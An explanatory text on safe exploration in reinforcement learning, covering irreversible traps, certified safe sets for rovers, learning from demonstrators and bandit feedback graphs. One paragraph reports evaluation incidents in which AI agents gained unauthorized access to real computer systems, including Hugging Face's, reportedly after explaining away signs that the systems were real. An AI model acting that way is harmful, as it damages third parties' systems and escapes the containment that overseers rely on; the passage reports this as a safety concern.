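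The agent survives only if it stops having recognisable opportunities to destroy itself, a condition Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary ability before it became unable to destroy itself. For example, an autopilot that cannot crash the plane probably has little control over it. The theorem is that the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. A slightly weaker version covers agents whose average shortfall approaches zero, even if they still make occasional mistakes.

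### Which premise to give up

The word "incapacitated" makes the result sound worse than it is for some agents. A chess program has no move that destroys it, so it meets the formal condition from the start without having lost anything. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word does not suit this case, and that destruction, narrowly defined, could become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to lost ability. The theorem even allows for an agent that makes its surroundings safe before it takes a fatal risk.

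The theorem also covers only what happens eventually, not how soon. A device with a service life of ten years needs good odds of surviving those ten years, so an agent that tries a dangerous action once a century may last long enough for its owner's purposes. But the designers can rely on this only if they know how dangerous the action is and how often the agent will try it.

Giving up the No Heaven assumption does not help much. The assumption already allows an environment to give the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not give near-maximum reward on nearly all of the steps that carry weight. The lever example violates the assumption if the untried lever is good, because an agent that gets 1 on every pull has nothing better to look for and can safely stop exploring. Designers could try to arrange something similar by giving an agent near-maximum reward forever and ensuring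 that it recognises this. Cohen and colleagues object that this would amount to freezing the agent's policy. They also show that the existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when a heaven is available. One of these agents uses a form of Thompson sampling, and two others explore according to how much information they expect to gain.

The theorem covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and this premise is more open to challenge. An environment in which the fourth jump off a wall brings endless reward is computable, but few designers would want an agent to take it seriously. If they build in the knowledge that jumping off walls never brings reward, the agent has no need to test it. Cohen and colleagues chose this broad class of environments because the real world does not consist of a limited number of fully visible states. A result confined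 to environments that do would leave open the hope that the difficulty disappears as AI advances. Prior knowledge can exempt an agent from the theorem, but that knowledge has to be right about which actions are fatal before the agent has tried any of them.

The remaining option is to stop requiring optimality in the long run. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. An agent that makes the same choice is not asymptotically optimal, but it can still be rational in the Bayesian sense. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in, updates these probabilities as it learns, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that does this for all computable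 environments, may at some point decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward of 1 and 1/4 to it doing so from the beginning. The remaining 1/4 is spread over later starting steps, with less probability the later the step. The discount rate is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a steady reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

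Suppose that the agent tries action 1 on the first step and goes back to action 0 for good if it gets nothing. The value of this plan is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

which is better than 0.5, so the agent should explore early on. The factor of 0.9 is there because the failed try uses up the first step, which carries a tenth of the total weight.

Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. The value of any plan that includes another try is then at most

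$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is below 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. The same calculation gives the same answer after a failure at any step from 9 on. This example has no trap. The agent stops because another try is unlikely to be worthwhile, and a chance of destruction would be a further reason to stop.

If the agent stops, there is a 1-in-103 chance that action 1 will begin to give rewards later and the agent will never find out. More importantly, a Bayes-optimal agent's caution depends on its starting beliefs. With q at 0.05 and 1,000 pulls, it pulls the untried lever and loses everything in one case out of 20. If its designers set q at 0.01 when the true figure is 0.3, it calculates correctly and still pulls the lever whenever it has ten or more steps left. The reply shows that an agent can have good reasons to leave some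 things untried, but it needs accurate information about the danger to choose the right ones. The agent that Cohen and colleagues propose avoids this problem by leaving exploration to a mentor.

### Going only where return is possible

An agent without a mentor can still explore if it knows enough to recognise some actions as safe in advance. The simplest rule is to enter a state only if there is a safe way back. Before driving into a hollow, a rover that knows how its moves work can check whether it could climb back out. If it can, the worst outcome is a wasted trip, and mistakes are reversible again.

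The agent also needs to know that the places along the way are safe, including some that it has never visited. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) solves this by starting from a small set of states known to be safe and gradually enlarging it. Each state s has a safety score g(s), which the agent can measure with some error when it is in that state. The state is safe if its score is at least a threshold h. For a rover, the score might depend on the slope of the ground.

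To judge a place from a distance, the agent relies on a smoothness bound, called a Lipschitz condition, under which the score can change by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose that its measurements show that the score at a safe state s′ is at least l(s′). It can then certify another state s without going there if

$$l(s') - L \cdot \lVert s - s' \rVert \ge h$$

where $\lVert s - s' \rVert$ is the distance between the two. The left side is the worst score that s could have.

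Suppose the rover can handle slopes of up to 29 degrees and the score is minus the tangent of the slope, so h is about −0.55. The rover has established that the ground under it slopes by no more than 17 degrees, which gives a score of at least −0.31. If L is 0.08, the score stays above h for about 3.1 units in every direction. The rover can drive to the edge of this area, take new measurements and perhaps certify more ground.

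The flat floor of a crater can score well even though the agent may be unable to get back out. The algorithm therefore adds a state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from the current set and return through certified states. The agent first visits states next to uncertified ground, choosing those whose scores are most uncertain. Once the uncertainty in the safe set is low enough, the agent starts collecting reward.

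Murali and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. They set δ at 0.05, so the risk is at most the 5% of the lever with q = 0.05. They simulated a rover on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain data, one-sixth of which was unsafe. Their algorithm had no safety violations and an earlier method had one, which is too small a difference to rank the two. They report that their algorithm certified 1,979 safe states and the earlier method 674. The grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells on that map, and their claim of nearly three times as many safe states needs checking.

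### What the agent must know beforehand

Before it moved, the rover in that experiment was given a safe place to start, the value of L, and a model of where each action would take it. It had to learn only which places were steep and which were rewarding.

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) let the agent learn the transitions as well. The agent starts with a rough model that gives several possible results for each action, including the true one. It takes an action only if every possible result is safe and leaves it with another safe action. As it collects data, it rules out some of the possible results, so more actions qualify as safe.

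They argue that safe exploration is almost impossible for an agent with no model at all, since it could learn which transitions are dangerous only by making them. They also prove that the safe zone cannot grow unless the environment has some kind of continuity. To enlarge the zone, the agent has to learn about actions outside it using data it can collect only from inside, and continuity makes that inference possible.

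One of their experiments shows how accurate the prior knowledge has to be. The agent controls the position and speed of a moving object and must keep both within limits. Breaking a limit can become unavoidable before it happens, because an object moving fast near the edge may not have room to stop. The true value of L in this task is 1.73.

| What the agent knew or assumed at the start | Share of the largest possible safe zone that it found |
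|---|---|
| L = 1.73, with a small region known exactly | 100% |
| L = 1.90, same region | 100% |
| L = 2.00, same region | 1.08% |
| L = 2.50, same region | 0.84% |
| L = 1.73, with at most a single point known exactly | 0.04% |

An estimate of L that was 10% too high did no harm, but one that was 16% too high stopped almost all exploration. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous, because the agent may certify unsafe actions. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the agent makes progress, but never going below the true value. Data from the real system can help find that value, but the agent collects its data inside the safe zone, so it could miss a sharper change outside.

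Even with correct assumptions, the agent may have to leave some safe areas unexplored. On a pendulum task, it found about 52% of the largest possible safe zone. If a dangerous strip separates two safe regions, an agent that expands its safe zone outward will normally stay in the region where it started.

Both methods assume that an action always has the same result in the same state, but a rover on sand may skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by requiring that the states a robot might slip into are also safe and allow a safe return. In 80 simulated trials on eight maps, the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. With this method, it reached the goal every time and never entered an unsafe state. An earlier method that planned as if every move would go as intended reached the goal in 35%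 of trials and broke the safety limit in 65%.

The robot in these trials knew the odds of slipping and started in a safe area. In a version with continuous movement, it broke the safety limit in some trials, which Shinde and colleagues attribute mainly to poor settings in the statistical model that estimated safety. As the noise increased, the method became more cautious and so reached the goal less often. Letting the robot accept less certainty when it was stuck made it more successful but less safe.

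Smoothness is a useful assumption for terrain, where nearby points tend to be alike. It does not help in the lever example, because the agent cannot learn from one lever whether the other is safe. It must either leave the untried lever alone or gamble on it. Some methods make the agent more careful by changing its goal, for instance to maximising its worst-case reward. Such an agent would never pull a lever that had even a small chance of being a trap, so it would never find out whether that lever was good.

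### Simulators and sealed environments

Another approach is to let the agent make its fatal mistakes in a simulator, where they waste only computing time. Yang and colleagues note that an agent trained this way does not need to explore safely, but that perfect simulators are rarely available for tasks such as driving. A simulator contains only what its designers already know, so if they leave out a trap, the agent may learn that the action leading into it is harmless. Plaut and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently general agent inevitably meets new situations once it leaves the lab.

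Training and testing also depend on the environment being sealed, because a reset undoes only what happened inside it. This condition failed at two AI companies in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) discusses an incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Although these incidents happened in evaluations, both companies also paused some reinforcement learning. Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most training, with some environments still paused. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a large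 reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Calling the agents' behaviour exploration is an interpretation. Anthropic says that cybersecurity evaluations favour models that are persistent and creative in probing their surroundings. But its preliminary explanation is that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. They may have been exploiting what they already knew instead of trying to learn something new. In either case, restarting the test environment does not reverse what the agents did to someone else's computers.

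## What an observer can learn by watching another agent

A rover can learn that a slope is too steep by watching another rover slide fatally into a crater, without losing its own samples. Social information is anything an agent learns from another agent's actions, transitions, rewards or answers. The observer is the agent that watches and then has to act for itself. The demonstrator is the agent it watches, whether or not that agent intends to teach.

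### The lever example with an observer

Suppose two agents have identical machines, each with the known lever and the untried one. As before, the untried lever is good with probability 0.1, a trap with probability q and a harmless dud otherwise. One agent, the demonstrator, pulls its untried lever. The other, the observer, sees the pull and the result before taking its own first step.

1. If the lever is good, the observer pulls its own copy from the start and earns $T$.
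2. If the lever is a dud, the observer stays with the known lever and earns $0.5T$.
3. If the lever is a trap, the demonstrator's machine jams. The observer's machine still works, so it stays with the known lever and earns $0.5T$.
4. The observer's expected total is therefore $0.1T + 0.9 \times 0.5T = 0.55T$.

The trap probability has dropped out, because a trap now costs the observer no more than a dud does. With 1,000 pulls, the expected totals are:

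| Chance of a trap, q | Agent that never tries | Demonstrator that tries | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 549.6 | 550 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 524.6 | 550 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 399.7 | 550 |

When there are no traps, watching saves the observer only 0.45, the average loss from trying the lever. When q is 0.3, the lever is too dangerous to try, so an agent on its own would settle for 500, and watching is worth 50.

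At q = 0.3, the demonstrator loses about 100 on average by trying the lever, which is more than one observer gains. The group needs at least three observers to do better overall than if nobody had tried. The observer also needs a separate machine to be safe, because a trap would jam a shared one for both agents.

### Four kinds of social information

An observer often sees less than this. The robot in the corridor with two doors doesn't know which door leads to the charger or whether the charger works. Suppose it can watch a second robot.

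- **Actions.** It sees the second robot turn towards the left-hand door, but not what happens next. This gives no direct evidence about rewards or transitions. It suggests that the second robot expects something good on the left, which is useful if the two robots want the same things.
- **Transitions.** It sees the second robot leave the corridor and arrive at the charger. This reduces its uncertainty about where a move can lead, but the charger may still be broken.
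- **Rewards.** It sees the second robot's battery level rise. Now it knows that the charger works, even if it missed which door the robot used.
- **Answers.** It asks the second robot which door to take, or whether the charger works. An answer can fill either gap, and the observer can ask about the state it is in instead of waiting for the other robot to pass through it.

In the lock example, an observer that sees every action of an agent opening the lock can open it in its first episode. An observer that sees only the states learns their order, but not which of the two actions leads from each state to the next. It has to guess, so it needs 11 episodes on average, the same as an agent that records its own failures. If a wrong action destroyed this observer instead of sending it back to the start, its chance of reaching the end would be 1 in 1,048,576.

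Observation also differs from imitation, which means doing what the demonstrator did. An observer uses what it saw to choose its own action, and may do the opposite. For example, if it sees the demonstrator pull a lever and the machine jam, it can avoid that lever. Imitation works only if the observer can see the demonstrator's actions, can perform them itself and wants the same results.

### Learning transitions from a demonstrator

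*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) studies an observer that sees which states a demonstrator passes through but not which actions it takes. The observer already knows how much reward each state would give it, so it only has to learn the transitions. The demonstrator may have a different goal. Price and Boutilier call the method implicit imitation because the observer uses the demonstrator's moves to improve its own estimates but doesn't have to follow the same path.

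The method changes a standard calculation called a Bellman backup. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards. A backup sets it to the reward in that state plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Repeating this for many states spreads value backwards from the goal, so the agent can tell which direction to take even from far away. But it needs good estimates of $p$ along the whole route, which a beginner doesn't have.

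The observer fills the gap by counting how often the demonstrator moved from $s$ to each next state. This gives an estimate $p_m(s' \mid s)$, which it adds to the calculation as one more option:

$$V(s) = R_o(s) + \gamma \max\left\{ \max_a \sum_{s'} p_o(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'),\; \sum_{s'} p_m(s' \mid s)\, V(s') \right\}$$

This equation is the augmented Bellman backup, where $R_o$ is the observer's own reward and $p_o$ is its estimate from its own experience. If the observer can do everything the demonstrator does, the extra term stands for one of the observer's own actions. The term would change nothing once the observer knew all the transitions, but it can change a great deal early in learning. Suppose the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the observer has seen the demonstrator go from A to B to the goal. The observer can give B a value of 0.9 and A a value of 0.81 before it has visited either.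 It still has to find out which of its actions leads from A to B, but it knows the search is worthwhile.

The estimate $p_m$ is little more than a guess in states the demonstrator has rarely or never visited, so the observer uses a confidence test. For each state, it calculates one value from its own experience and another from the demonstrator's moves. To choose between them, it subtracts c times the standard error from each and picks the value with the higher result. Suppose c = 5, the demonstrator's moves give a value of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, and the observer's own experience gives 0.5 with a standard error of 0.02. The results are 0.3 and 0.4, so the observer uses its own estimate of 0.5.

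Price and Boutilier tested this on a grid with four rewarding cells that no agent could enter. The observer's starting beliefs allowed diagonal moves into these cells, and the demonstrator never went near enough to show that such moves were impossible. Without the confidence test, the observer consistently got stuck trying to reach the cells. With c = 5, it consistently escaped and did only slightly worse than an agent with no demonstrator.

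The benefit was much larger in a maze, a 25-by-25 grid with 286 obstacles and dead ends up to 22 steps long. The shortest route to the goal took 133 steps, and one move in ten went wrong at random. The observer reached the goal reliably after about 20,000 steps. An agent learning alone needed about 200,000 and never reached the goal in its first 20,000. These figures are averages over ten runs and exclude any steps the demonstrator took to learn the route. Agents returned to the start after each success, and the maze had no traps, so a wrong guess about the demonstrator's action only wasted time.

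In another maze, the demonstrator and the observer had different goals, so simply copying the demonstrator would have taken the observer to the wrong place. The observer had found a long, safe route to its own goal. There was also a shortcut, but cells on both sides of it sent the agent back to the start, so a beginner making random moves seldom got through. After watching the demonstrator use the shortcut, the observer added it to its own route and almost doubled the rate at which it reached its goal.

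### Checking that the observer can make the same move

The augmented backup assumes that the observer can make every move it sees. If it can't, it assigns a high value to a state where the demonstrator succeeded and keeps returning there, but never obtains that value. More observation doesn't help, because the observer's mistake is about its own abilities, not the demonstrator's.

Price and Boutilier therefore added a feasibility test. In each state, the observer compares the results of each of its own actions with the demonstrator's move. For every possible next state it calculates

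$$\frac{\lvert p_o(s' \mid s, a) - p_m(s' \mid s) \rvert}{\text{pooled standard error}}$$

A large value suggests that the action and the move lead to that state with different probabilities. If every action the observer has fails the comparison for at least one next state, the observer concludes that it cannot reproduce the move and drops the extra term for the state where the move starts. Until it has enough data, it assumes that it can reproduce the move. The observer tends to correct this assumption if it is wrong, because the inflated value draws it back to the state, where it collects the missing data.

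They tested this with a demonstrator that could move north, south, east and west, and an observer that had two diagonal moves in place of east and west. Without the feasibility test, the observer had some early successes but often got stuck trying to copy an eastward step, and an agent with no demonstrator overtook it. An observer with the test learned faster than both.

The observer collects the data for this test by trying its own actions, so the test is a form of exploration and can lose reward. In another experiment, the goal, worth 1, lay across a river three steps wide, and each step in the river carried a penalty of 0.2. The demonstrator crossed with an eastward step that the observers could not make. Two observers followed it into the water and lost reward. One concluded that the move was impossible and avoided the river from then on, so it never reached the goal. The other searched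 at random for a detour of a few steps around the impossible move, found one and soon learned the best route. An agent with no demonstrator found the goal in only one of ten runs. Following the demonstrator was worth the early losses here, but if the river had been a trap, neither observer would have survived long enough to finish the test.

### Seeing the rewards of other options

Rewards are easier to study in bandits, where there are no transitions to learn. Suppose a beach has five ice-cream pitches in a row. Each day a seller picks one and can see how much the sellers on the adjacent pitches earn. Assume the seller would have earned the same amount on those pitches.

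Mannor and Shamir (2011), in *From Bandits to Experts*, represent this kind of information as a graph in which each option is a point and a line joins two options if choosing either one reveals the reward of the other. For the beach, the graph is 1–2–3–4–5. The graph's independence number, α, is the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. Here α is 3, because pitches 1, 3 and 5 form such a set and no set of four pitches does. It would be 1 if every pitch were visible from every other, and 5 if no pitch were visible from any other, in which case the seller would face an ordinary bandit problem.

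Mannor and Shamir proved that these extra observations reduce regret from roughly $\sqrt{KT}$ to $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of options. Regret grows with the square root of T, rather than with ln T as in the earlier bandit results, because rewards here may change arbitrarily from day to day. Regret is measured against the best single pitch in hindsight.

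The seller's algorithm picks pitches at random and gives more probability to those with better estimates. Whenever it sees a pitch's takings, it divides them by the probability of having seen them, so that pitches it seldom sees are not undercounted. A small probability makes for a noisy estimate. The overall noise depends on

$$Q = \sum_i \frac{\text{probability of choosing pitch } i}{\text{probability of seeing pitch } i}$$

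If the seller picks all five pitches equally often, it sees each end pitch on two days in five and each of the others on three days in five. Q is then 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 2. Without the neighbours' takings, it would be 5. Mannor and Shamir showed that Q never exceeds α, whatever the probabilities. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *From Bandits to Experts*, used this to prove that

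$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\, \alpha T}{2}$$

where η controls how strongly the algorithm reacts to new data. The best choice of η gives a bound of $\sqrt{2 \alpha T \ln K}$. Over 10,000 days, that is about 401 for a seller who sees only its own takings, 311 for one who also sees its neighbours' and 179 for one who sees all five pitches.

Two neighbours therefore help only modestly, but the gain can be large when many options are visible together. If 100 pitches lie in four coves, and all the pitches in a cove are visible from one another, α is 4 and the bound is a fifth of what it would be if each pitch were hidden from the others. This ratio somewhat overstates the benefit, because it leaves out a logarithmic factor that an ordinary bandit does not need. *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) proved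 that this factor is unavoidable in the worst case whenever α is smaller than K.

The seller may also have to give up reward to get a better view. Suppose 100 pitches are hidden from one another but all are visible from a pier where nobody buys ice cream. Then α is 100, and over 10,000 days $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ is 1,000. A seller who spends some days on the pier can reduce regret to about $T^{2/3}$, or 464, ignoring constants and logarithms. This advantage lasts until T reaches α³, which is a million days here. Likewise, *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2023) finds that $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ is the right rate when T is large compared with α³ but can be far from the best possible when T is small. An earlier paper of the same name, by Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), covers problems in which an agent may not see the reward of its own choice. If no choice reveals the reward of some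 option, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

Knowing what it could have seen from elsewhere can also help the seller. In *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016), the agent sees some extra rewards but never learns the full graph, so it cannot calculate how likely it was to see each one. If rewards can change in any way, its worst-case regret returns to $\sqrt{KT}$, as if it had ignored the extra rewards. If each option has a fixed reward distribution, the extra rewards still help.

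### Letting another agent do the exploring

*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) studies a bandit in which one agent learns from its own pulls while an observer sees both the pulls and the rewards. By the Lai–Robbins result, the first agent's regret must keep growing with ln T, but the observer's regret can stay below a fixed limit no matter how large T gets.

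This is possible because the first agent has to keep checking the worse arms. If it has pulled every arm at least γ ln t times by step t, for a large enough constant γ, the observer can use those samples to compare the arms. The observer's chance of ranking them wrongly then falls as a power of t. If that chance were 1/t², for example, the expected number of mistakes over unlimited time would be 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. The observer never has to pull an arm to test it, and the samples of bad arms it learns from count towards the first agent's regret.

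The observer can learn from the first agent even without seeing the rewards. Jung and colleagues proved that if the first agent reliably keeps its average regret close to zero in the long run, the observer needs to know only how often that agent has pulled each arm. To keep its regret that low, the agent must pull the best arm nearly every time, so the counts show which arm is best.

### Working backwards from actions to rewards

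An observer needs to know only which arm is best as long as that arm remains available. If it disappears, or if the observer wants to know whether a cheaper arm is nearly as good, the observer also needs to know how much lower the other arms' average rewards are. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) define the inverse bandit problem as estimating each arm's average reward from the sequence of arms a demonstrator pulled, without seeing any rewards. The observer is told the best arm's average reward but not which arm it is. It needs that average because adding the same amount to every arm's reward would not change how the demonstrator behaves.

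The moment at which a demonstrator gives up on an arm can reveal how bad the arm is. One common algorithm, successive elimination, pulls all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average falls behind the leader's by at least 2C, where

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

and n is the number of times it has pulled each remaining arm. The observer can count n, so when the demonstrator drops an arm, the observer can calculate 2C and use it as an estimate of the gap. In a run of a million steps, an arm that the demonstrator drops after about 440 pulls is about 0.5 worse than the best. One that survives for about 11,000 pulls is only about 0.1 worse.

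Guo and colleagues also proved a limit on how accurate any such method can be. For arms that pay 1 or 0 with averages between 0.25 and 0.75, and for any arm i that is not the best, there is a second, similar problem such that on at least one of the two

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \hat{\mu}_i - \mu_i \rvert \;\ge\; \frac{1}{16} \min\left( \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\, 1 \right)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the arm's true average, $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the observer's estimate and $\mathbb{E}[n_i]$ is the expected number of times the demonstrator pulls the arm in the first problem. The limit holds because even an observer that saw the rewards would have only $n_i$ samples of the arm, and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The estimates from successive elimination and from upper confidence bound rules come within a logarithmic factor of this limit. An observer that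 knows which algorithm the demonstrator uses therefore loses little by not seeing the rewards.

That proviso is important. A demonstrator might pull arms at random for the first $T^{2/3}$ steps (10,000 when $T$ is a million) and then stick with the arm that had the highest average. Its regret is low enough to count as successful learning, and it samples every arm many times. But the random pulls don't depend on the rewards, so an observer can tell from its actions which arm won but not by how much. Pull counts alone aren't enough either. They rank the arms, but Guo and colleagues show that a simple formula for estimating the reward gaps from the counts keeps a constant error however long the demonstration lasts.

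For two arms, the observer's error is roughly $\sqrt{\Delta / R}$, where Δ is the gap between the arms and R is the demonstrator's regret. A demonstrator that pulls the worse arm more often therefore gives the observer more information about it. A demonstrator that knows the best arm from the start has no regret, and its actions show only that the other arms are worse.

### Recovering what the demonstrator believes

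Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, estimate how far below the best arm the demonstrator believes each arm to be, which may differ from the truth. In exchange, the observer doesn't have to know the demonstrator's exact algorithm. It needs only a reasonable estimate of the probability of each choice and the knowledge that the demonstrator chooses at random in a way that resembles Thompson sampling.

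Their reference demonstrator chooses arm $a$ with probability

$$q_a = v\!\left( \frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a} \right)$$

where $\mu_a$ is its current estimate of the arm's average, $\sigma_a$ is its uncertainty about that estimate, $v$ is a rising function such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can calculate $\sigma_a$ from the pull counts if it knows the demonstrator's initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards. It then applies the inverse of $v$ to each probability and subtracts one arm from another, which removes κ:

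$$\mu_b - \mu_a = \sigma_b\, v^{-1}(q_b) - \sigma_a\, v^{-1}(q_a)$$

Suppose there are two arms, $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution and both uncertainties are 0.1. If the demonstrator picks arm b 70% of the time, it believes b is better by about 0.105. An error of 0.09 percentage points in the 70% figure would change the observer's estimate of this difference by only about 0.0005. If the demonstrator picks b 99.9% of the time, it believes b is better by about 0.62. At 99.99%, the difference is about 0.74, so the same change of 0.09 percentage points moves the estimate by more than 0.12.

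An observer cannot measure probabilities that finely. In one set of simulations, the demonstrator had four arms and kept its probability of choosing each arm fixed within each batch of pulls, so the observer could estimate these probabilities by counting choices. Petriconi and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such estimates. For 20 batches of 1,000 pulls each, the bound puts all the estimates within about 0.064 of the true probabilities with 95% confidence. An arm that the demonstrator picks once in 1,000 pulls is therefore hard to tell from one it picks once in 20.

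They therefore estimate a gap only on steps where the demonstrator picks an arm other than its favourite and both arms have a reasonable chance of being picked. In simulations with Thompson sampling and similar algorithms, the share of such steps fell towards zero as the demonstrator settled on one arm. The overall error also fell, but mainly because they counted steps without an estimate as having no error. The average error on steps with an estimate levelled off once such steps became rare.

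### A demonstrator that has settled

Watching for longer helps the observer only slowly. Petriconi and colleagues point out that an efficient demonstrator pulls a rejected arm only about ln T times in T steps, so the limit that Guo and colleagues proved falls only as $1/\sqrt{\ln T}$. To halve the limit it had after 1,000 steps, the observer would have to keep watching until step one trillion.

Suppose that in the lever example q is 0.05, and the observer arrives after the demonstrator has settled and can see only actions. The observer watches the demonstrator pull the known lever every time. It considers it equally likely that the demonstrator tried the other lever earlier and went back, and that the demonstrator never tried it. It also assumes that a demonstrator with a jammed machine would go back to the known lever.

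The observer can rule out only the possibility that the demonstrator tried the lever and found it good, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, leaving a total of 0.95. The chance that the lever is good falls from 10% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and the chance that it is a trap rises from 5% to the same 5.3%. A dud is still 17 times as likely as a trap, because the demonstrator behaves the same way in both cases. Before watching, the observer would have tried the lever with any horizon above 17 steps. Now a good lever is no more likely than a trap, so the observer should never try it. If the demonstrator never tested the lever, the observer may be passing up a good one because of a choice based on no evidence.

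## Training agents with demonstrations and expert company

The observer in the last example arrived too late to see the demonstrator try anything. Researchers who train agents can avoid this by recording a complete performance of the task. How much exploration the recording saves depends, sometimes heavily, on how well the agent would have explored without it, as the lock example shows.

### A demonstrated lock

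The table gives the average number of episodes that two kinds of agent need to open the 20-state lock.

| Agent | No demonstration | States only | States and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random and learns only from reward | 1,048,576 | 21, if each demonstrated state earns a reward | 1 |
| Records where each action led | 11 | 11 | 1 |

A demonstration with visible actions saves about a million episodes compared with random exploration, but only ten compared with an agent that keeps a record.

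A demonstration that shows only the states doesn't save the record-keeping agent any episodes, because the agent still has to find the right actions. It helps the random agent much more if the designers use the demonstrated states to reward it after every correct step instead of only at the end. Suppose they give it a small reward for reaching each new state in the demonstrated order, and it repeats any action that has earned one. It then makes an average of one wrong choice per state before finding the right action, so it needs about 21 episodes.

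### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses a series of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and other dangers. To reach the first key, the player climbs down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jumps over a skull and climbs up a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random, which has to get through every part by luck, earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. The game became a standard test of exploration, and researchers gave their agents very different kinds of help.

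Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, gave their agent the screens, actions and rewards from five games by a human player, a total of 17,949 transitions. The agent trained on these before it started playing, and kept them afterwards alongside its own experience. It learned a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. A recording seldom shows more than one action in the same state, so the values of the other actions are arbitrary and some are far too high. Hester and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

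$$J_E = \max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a) \right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the human's action, and $l$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the human's action has a value of 0.5 and an untried one has a value of 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.2. The penalty is 0 only when the human's action has a value at least 0.8 higher than every other action's. The agent therefore begins by imitating the human. The penalty applies only to the human's data, so the agent learns from its own games through rewards alone.

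This agent averaged 4,638 points over its best stretch of play. A similar agent without demonstrations averaged 0.1, and one that only imitated the human averaged 576. All three scored far below the human, whose lowest score was 32,300.

Hester and colleagues compared an agent trained with demonstrations to one trained without them on 42 Atari games. The agent with demonstrations did better over the first million steps in 41 of the games, and the other agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. By their list of final scores, however, the agent without demonstrations eventually had the higher-scoring best stretch in 22 of the 42 games.

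Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) worked with less information in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*. Their videos lacked any record of the players' actions or rewards, and the picture differed from the agent's screen in size and colour. They first trained a network on three videos to estimate how far apart in time two frames were, and to match frames with sounds. This taught the network to recognise the same situation in different recordings. They then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along one video and gave the agent a reward of 0.5 whenever its screen closely resembled the next checkpoint.

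This setup corresponds to the lock example in which the demonstration shows the states and each one earns a reward. The agent still had to find the actions itself, but it no longer had to wait for the game's own rewards. It averaged 58,175 points with both game and checkpoint rewards, and 37,233 with checkpoint rewards alone. The same learning algorithm without checkpoints never scored. An agent whose checkpoints relied on comparing raw pixels also made no progress, so the video was useful only if the agent could tell which part of the video matched its own situation.

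Salimans and Chen trained an agent on a single human game that scored 71,500, recorded with a tool that let the player rewind after mistakes. The agent could start from any saved state in the recording. It first practised near the end, and the starting point moved back when at least 20% of its attempts matched the human's score from that point.

In the lock, such an agent would begin in state 20, where one of two actions opens the lock. After succeeding there, it would begin in state 19, then state 18, and so on. If it repeated actions that had worked, it would take one wrong action on average in each new state before finding the right one and continuing to the end. It would need about 230 actions in total, compared with 2.1 million for random exploration from the start. Salimans and Chen tested a problem with the same structure and found that training time grew with the square of the number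 of states, but exponentially when every attempt began in the first state.

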